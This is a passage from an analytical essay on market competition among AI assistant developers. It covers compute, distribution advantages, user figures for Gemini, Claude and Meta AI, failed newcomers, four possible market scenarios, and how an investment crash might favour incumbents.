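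Grok had both data centres and a place inside X, where hundreds of millions of people could see it. SpaceX reports 117 million monthly Grok users in its filing but does not explain how it counts use inside X. At the end of 2025 Grok's developer, xAI, had computing power equal to about 550,000 H100 chips, or one for about every 210 monthly users, while OpenAI had one for about every 650. The comparison is rough because both companies also use chips for research, but it helps explain why SpaceX could rent a whole data centre to Anthropic.

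A company's popularity matches the compute it uses more closely than the compute it owns. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used the most compute of the leading developers at the end of 2025, in the same order as in Sensor Tower's ranking. But popularity also brings in money to pay for compute. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch, when OpenAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a seventeenth of what it used two years later.

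### Was it the product or the placement?

Gemini's growth is the best evidence that incumbents have an advantage. Gemini had about 400 million monthly users in May 2025, and Google announced on 11 August 2026 that it had passed a billion (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and can promote Gemini to anyone who uses Android, Chrome or its search engine.

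However, Google had most of these advantages throughout, while Gemini's growth varied a lot. The app went from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million by October, just after Google released a popular image editor nicknamed Nano Banana. The next 100 million took about four months. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app grew 54 per cent over the year to October 2026 but only about 5 per cent over the last three months.

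Website visits show the same slowdown. 林 reports that Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated Gemini's share of visits to AI assistants' websites at 13.6 per cent in October 2025, about 27.8 per cent in May 2026 and 24.2 per cent in October 2026. Over the year, Claude's share rose from 2.3 to 11.5 per cent, although no phone maker installs it. Siegler blames Google's weak summer partly on internal confusion and on models the company announced but did not deliver.

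These figures leave out phone apps, where placement on Android should help Gemini most, and AI Mode, the assistant in Google's search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users. An assistant can also gain users while its share of visits falls. From 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to its smallest model, which may have driven some users away.

Prompts, the requests that people type or speak, are a closer measure of how much people use each assistant. Comscore, an audience measurement company, compared seven assistants in the United States. Gemini's share of prompts rose from 17 per cent in January 2026 to 30 per cent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 per cent. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes ChatGPT's decline to people trying competing products and making them part of their routine. This differs from web search, where most people never tried a second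 product. Comscore did not say how many people it measured, so the exact shares are uncertain.

By Meta's count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, faster than ChatGPT or Gemini, because Meta put it inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Yet it had less than 5 per cent of the market Sensor Tower measures, or fewer than 120 million users. Sensor Tower presumably does not count people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, so most of Meta's billion seem to have used the assistant only in apps they had opened for another reason.

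Muse has to attract people to its own app, and Siegler writes that it was still the most popular app in Apple's App Store a month after launch. Sora, OpenAI's video app, held that position for only a few days even though OpenAI promoted it in ChatGPT. Promotion can get people to try an app, but they stay only if they like it. One good month is little evidence that Muse's users will stay.

The best available evidence on whether new assistants can compete with preinstalled ones is Claude's growth. Similarweb estimates that its mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. Estimates of Claude's size vary, but such a rise would be very unlikely if people used only the assistants that came with their phones. A proper test, which we lack, would give similar people different default assistants and see what they used months later, as Allcott and colleagues did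 with Bing.

### Newcomers that gave up

Looking only at successful newcomers makes entry seem easier than it is. In 2024, three well-funded newcomers largely gave up training leading models, and their founders joined incumbents.

Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022, made an assistant called Pi. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned to use 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection presented the change as a move into custom models for businesses, not as a retreat from the cost of compute. But renting 22,000 H100s would cost about $530 million a year at the October 2026 index price, so the $1.3 billion would have lasted less than two and a half years.

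Lack of users was at least as large a problem. Britain's competition authority, which cleared the deal in September 2024, found that Pi had a very small share of the market and had not kept its user numbers growing.

Adept was developing agents that operate office software. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues joined Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Adept attributed the move partly to the cost of models, saying that if it kept building its own, it would have to spend much of its attention on raising money instead of on its agents.

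Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users when its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in August 2024. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's models. Character.AI said that good models from other developers had become available since it started, so it could use those and put more resources into its product. It did not mention compute costs, but saving on them is the main reason to use someone else's model.

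xAI kept training its own models but gave up its independence. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, gave computing as the reason. He said that the electricity available on the ground could not meet AI's needs and that SpaceX would put data centres in orbit. xAI also needed money, since it was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in 2025.

Companies give flattering reasons for such decisions, so their statements are weak evidence. Still, they cite or imply the cost of training more often than the cost of answering users. Character.AI, the most popular of the three that lost their founders, kept its product running and saved on training. This is what you would expect if small companies are at a greater disadvantage in training than in serving.

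The deals also let incumbents hire a rival's best people without buying the rival. The British authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but other authorities may lack the power to review a deal made up of job offers and a licence.

### Who has entered since 2024?

All three assistants with more than 5 per cent of the market, as measured by Sensor Tower, launched in 2022 or 2023. No later entrant has reached that share, although several have grown quickly.

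DeepSeek released its app in January 2025, and within weeks it was the most downloaded free app in the American App Store, although the company had spent far less than its American rivals and had no contract with a phone maker. In February, demand left DeepSeek short of servers, and it had to stop selling new API credit for almost three weeks. Any popular newcomer is likely to face a similar shortage.

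Manus, an agent that a start-up built on other companies' models, launched in March 2025 and passed $100 million in annualised revenue by December. That month Meta agreed to buy it. Its growth suggests that a company that does not train models can still enter the market, but its owners chose to sell to an incumbent rather than compete with one.

Instinct and Town, two personal agents from start-ups, attracted early enthusiasm in 2026, mostly from venture capitalists on social media, according to Siegler. Six weeks after he wrote about them on 1 September, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were all in the same market. He speculates that Apple might buy Instinct. Another agent, OpenClaw, was popular earlier in the year and then faded.

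Incumbents cannot count on unrestricted access either. Siegler notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from using its shop. An assistant that buys things for people needs the shops' permission, and many of the largest shops and platforms belong to companies with their own assistants.

Claude's growth shows that an assistant with a small audience could still become one of the leaders in 2026. But Anthropic had been developing models since 2021 and had raised billions of dollars. A company that started in 2026 would first have to match Anthropic's existing models.

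### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, describes four ways the market might develop. They depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money a company needs to build a competitive one.

If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, Gahntz calls the outcome Generic AI, after medicines that have lost their patents. Models become worth little by themselves, and profits move to applications and to whoever controls access to users. If models are interchangeable but expensive to build, he calls the outcome Brent Crude AI, after the oil. Only a few very large companies can afford to produce the models, and owners of data centres and chips earn most of the money.

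In the Big AI scenario, models stay different from each other and expensive. Each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and a handful of companies share the profits. Gahntz thinks only this scenario justifies the valuations of the leading AI developers. In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, general models become largely interchangeable, but companies with data from a particular industry keep a lead in it without needing enormous capital.

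Training costs about $1.5 billion a run, which points to one of the two expensive scenarios. Evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues in *A Change in AI Strategy* that they have just become so. Tunguz points out that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 per cent to win customers, and that the strongest models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent in August 2026 to the mid-40s. But Anthropic's revenue grew fastest when customers preferred its models and slowed when they were disappointed, which would not happen if customers regarded all models as the same. The market may be splitting, with interchangeable models for routine work and Big AI for the hardest tasks.

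Newcomers would still need to reach users even if models became cheaper and more similar. Tunguz expects control of the app that people use to become the main advantage, and Gahntz expects distribution to become more valuable in the Generic AI scenario. An assistant that no longer gave better answers would have more trouble persuading people to leave the one on their phone. Google, Apple and Meta could therefore gain from the fall in costs that lets more companies build models. Chip makers and owners of computing capacity do well in all four of Gahntz's scenarios.

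### What a crash would do

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an investment collapse like the American railroad crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

US railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. In the early 1870s, spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5 per cent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). The panic of 1873 ended the boom, and much of the industry changed hands over the following decades. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railroad mileage, and a syndicate led by J.P. Morgan had reorganised bankrupt lines. These figures come from *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton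 University.

The hyperscalers' capital spending of about $777 billion in 2026 is roughly 2.5 per cent of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. That is about half the share that railroad spending reached at its peak. According to Fortune, investors until recently also took comfort from the incumbents' profits, which the railroads did not have. But Alphabet and Meta now spend more than they take in.

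The incumbents would still survive a crash more easily than newcomers. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Even after losing $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, it made a net profit of $26.5 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter and owes its computing suppliers $70.7 billion over the following year. If its revenue fell sharply, it would need new money when investors were least willing to provide it. Google and Amazon would be obvious rescuers because they are its shareholders and suppliers.

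The comparison with railroads has two weaknesses. First, the buyer of a bankrupt railroad got a route that competitors could not cheaply copy, and the land and track stayed useful for decades. AI chips lose value within a few years, and a glut of them would lower rental prices for everyone, including newcomers. Second, open-weight models would remain available even if their developers failed. CITP suggests that these models could support later innovation after a crash, if regulation allows it.

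Railroads also consolidated before American competition law existed or while it was new. Regulators can now block mergers, although the deals of 2024 suggest that an incumbent can get much of what it wants from a struggling rival without merging with it.

A crash would therefore affect newcomers differently depending on when they signed their contracts. Those with long compute commitments would keep paying boom-time prices, much as overbuilt railroads still owed their bondholders. A company founded after the crash could rent the same chips for much less, if it could find investors.
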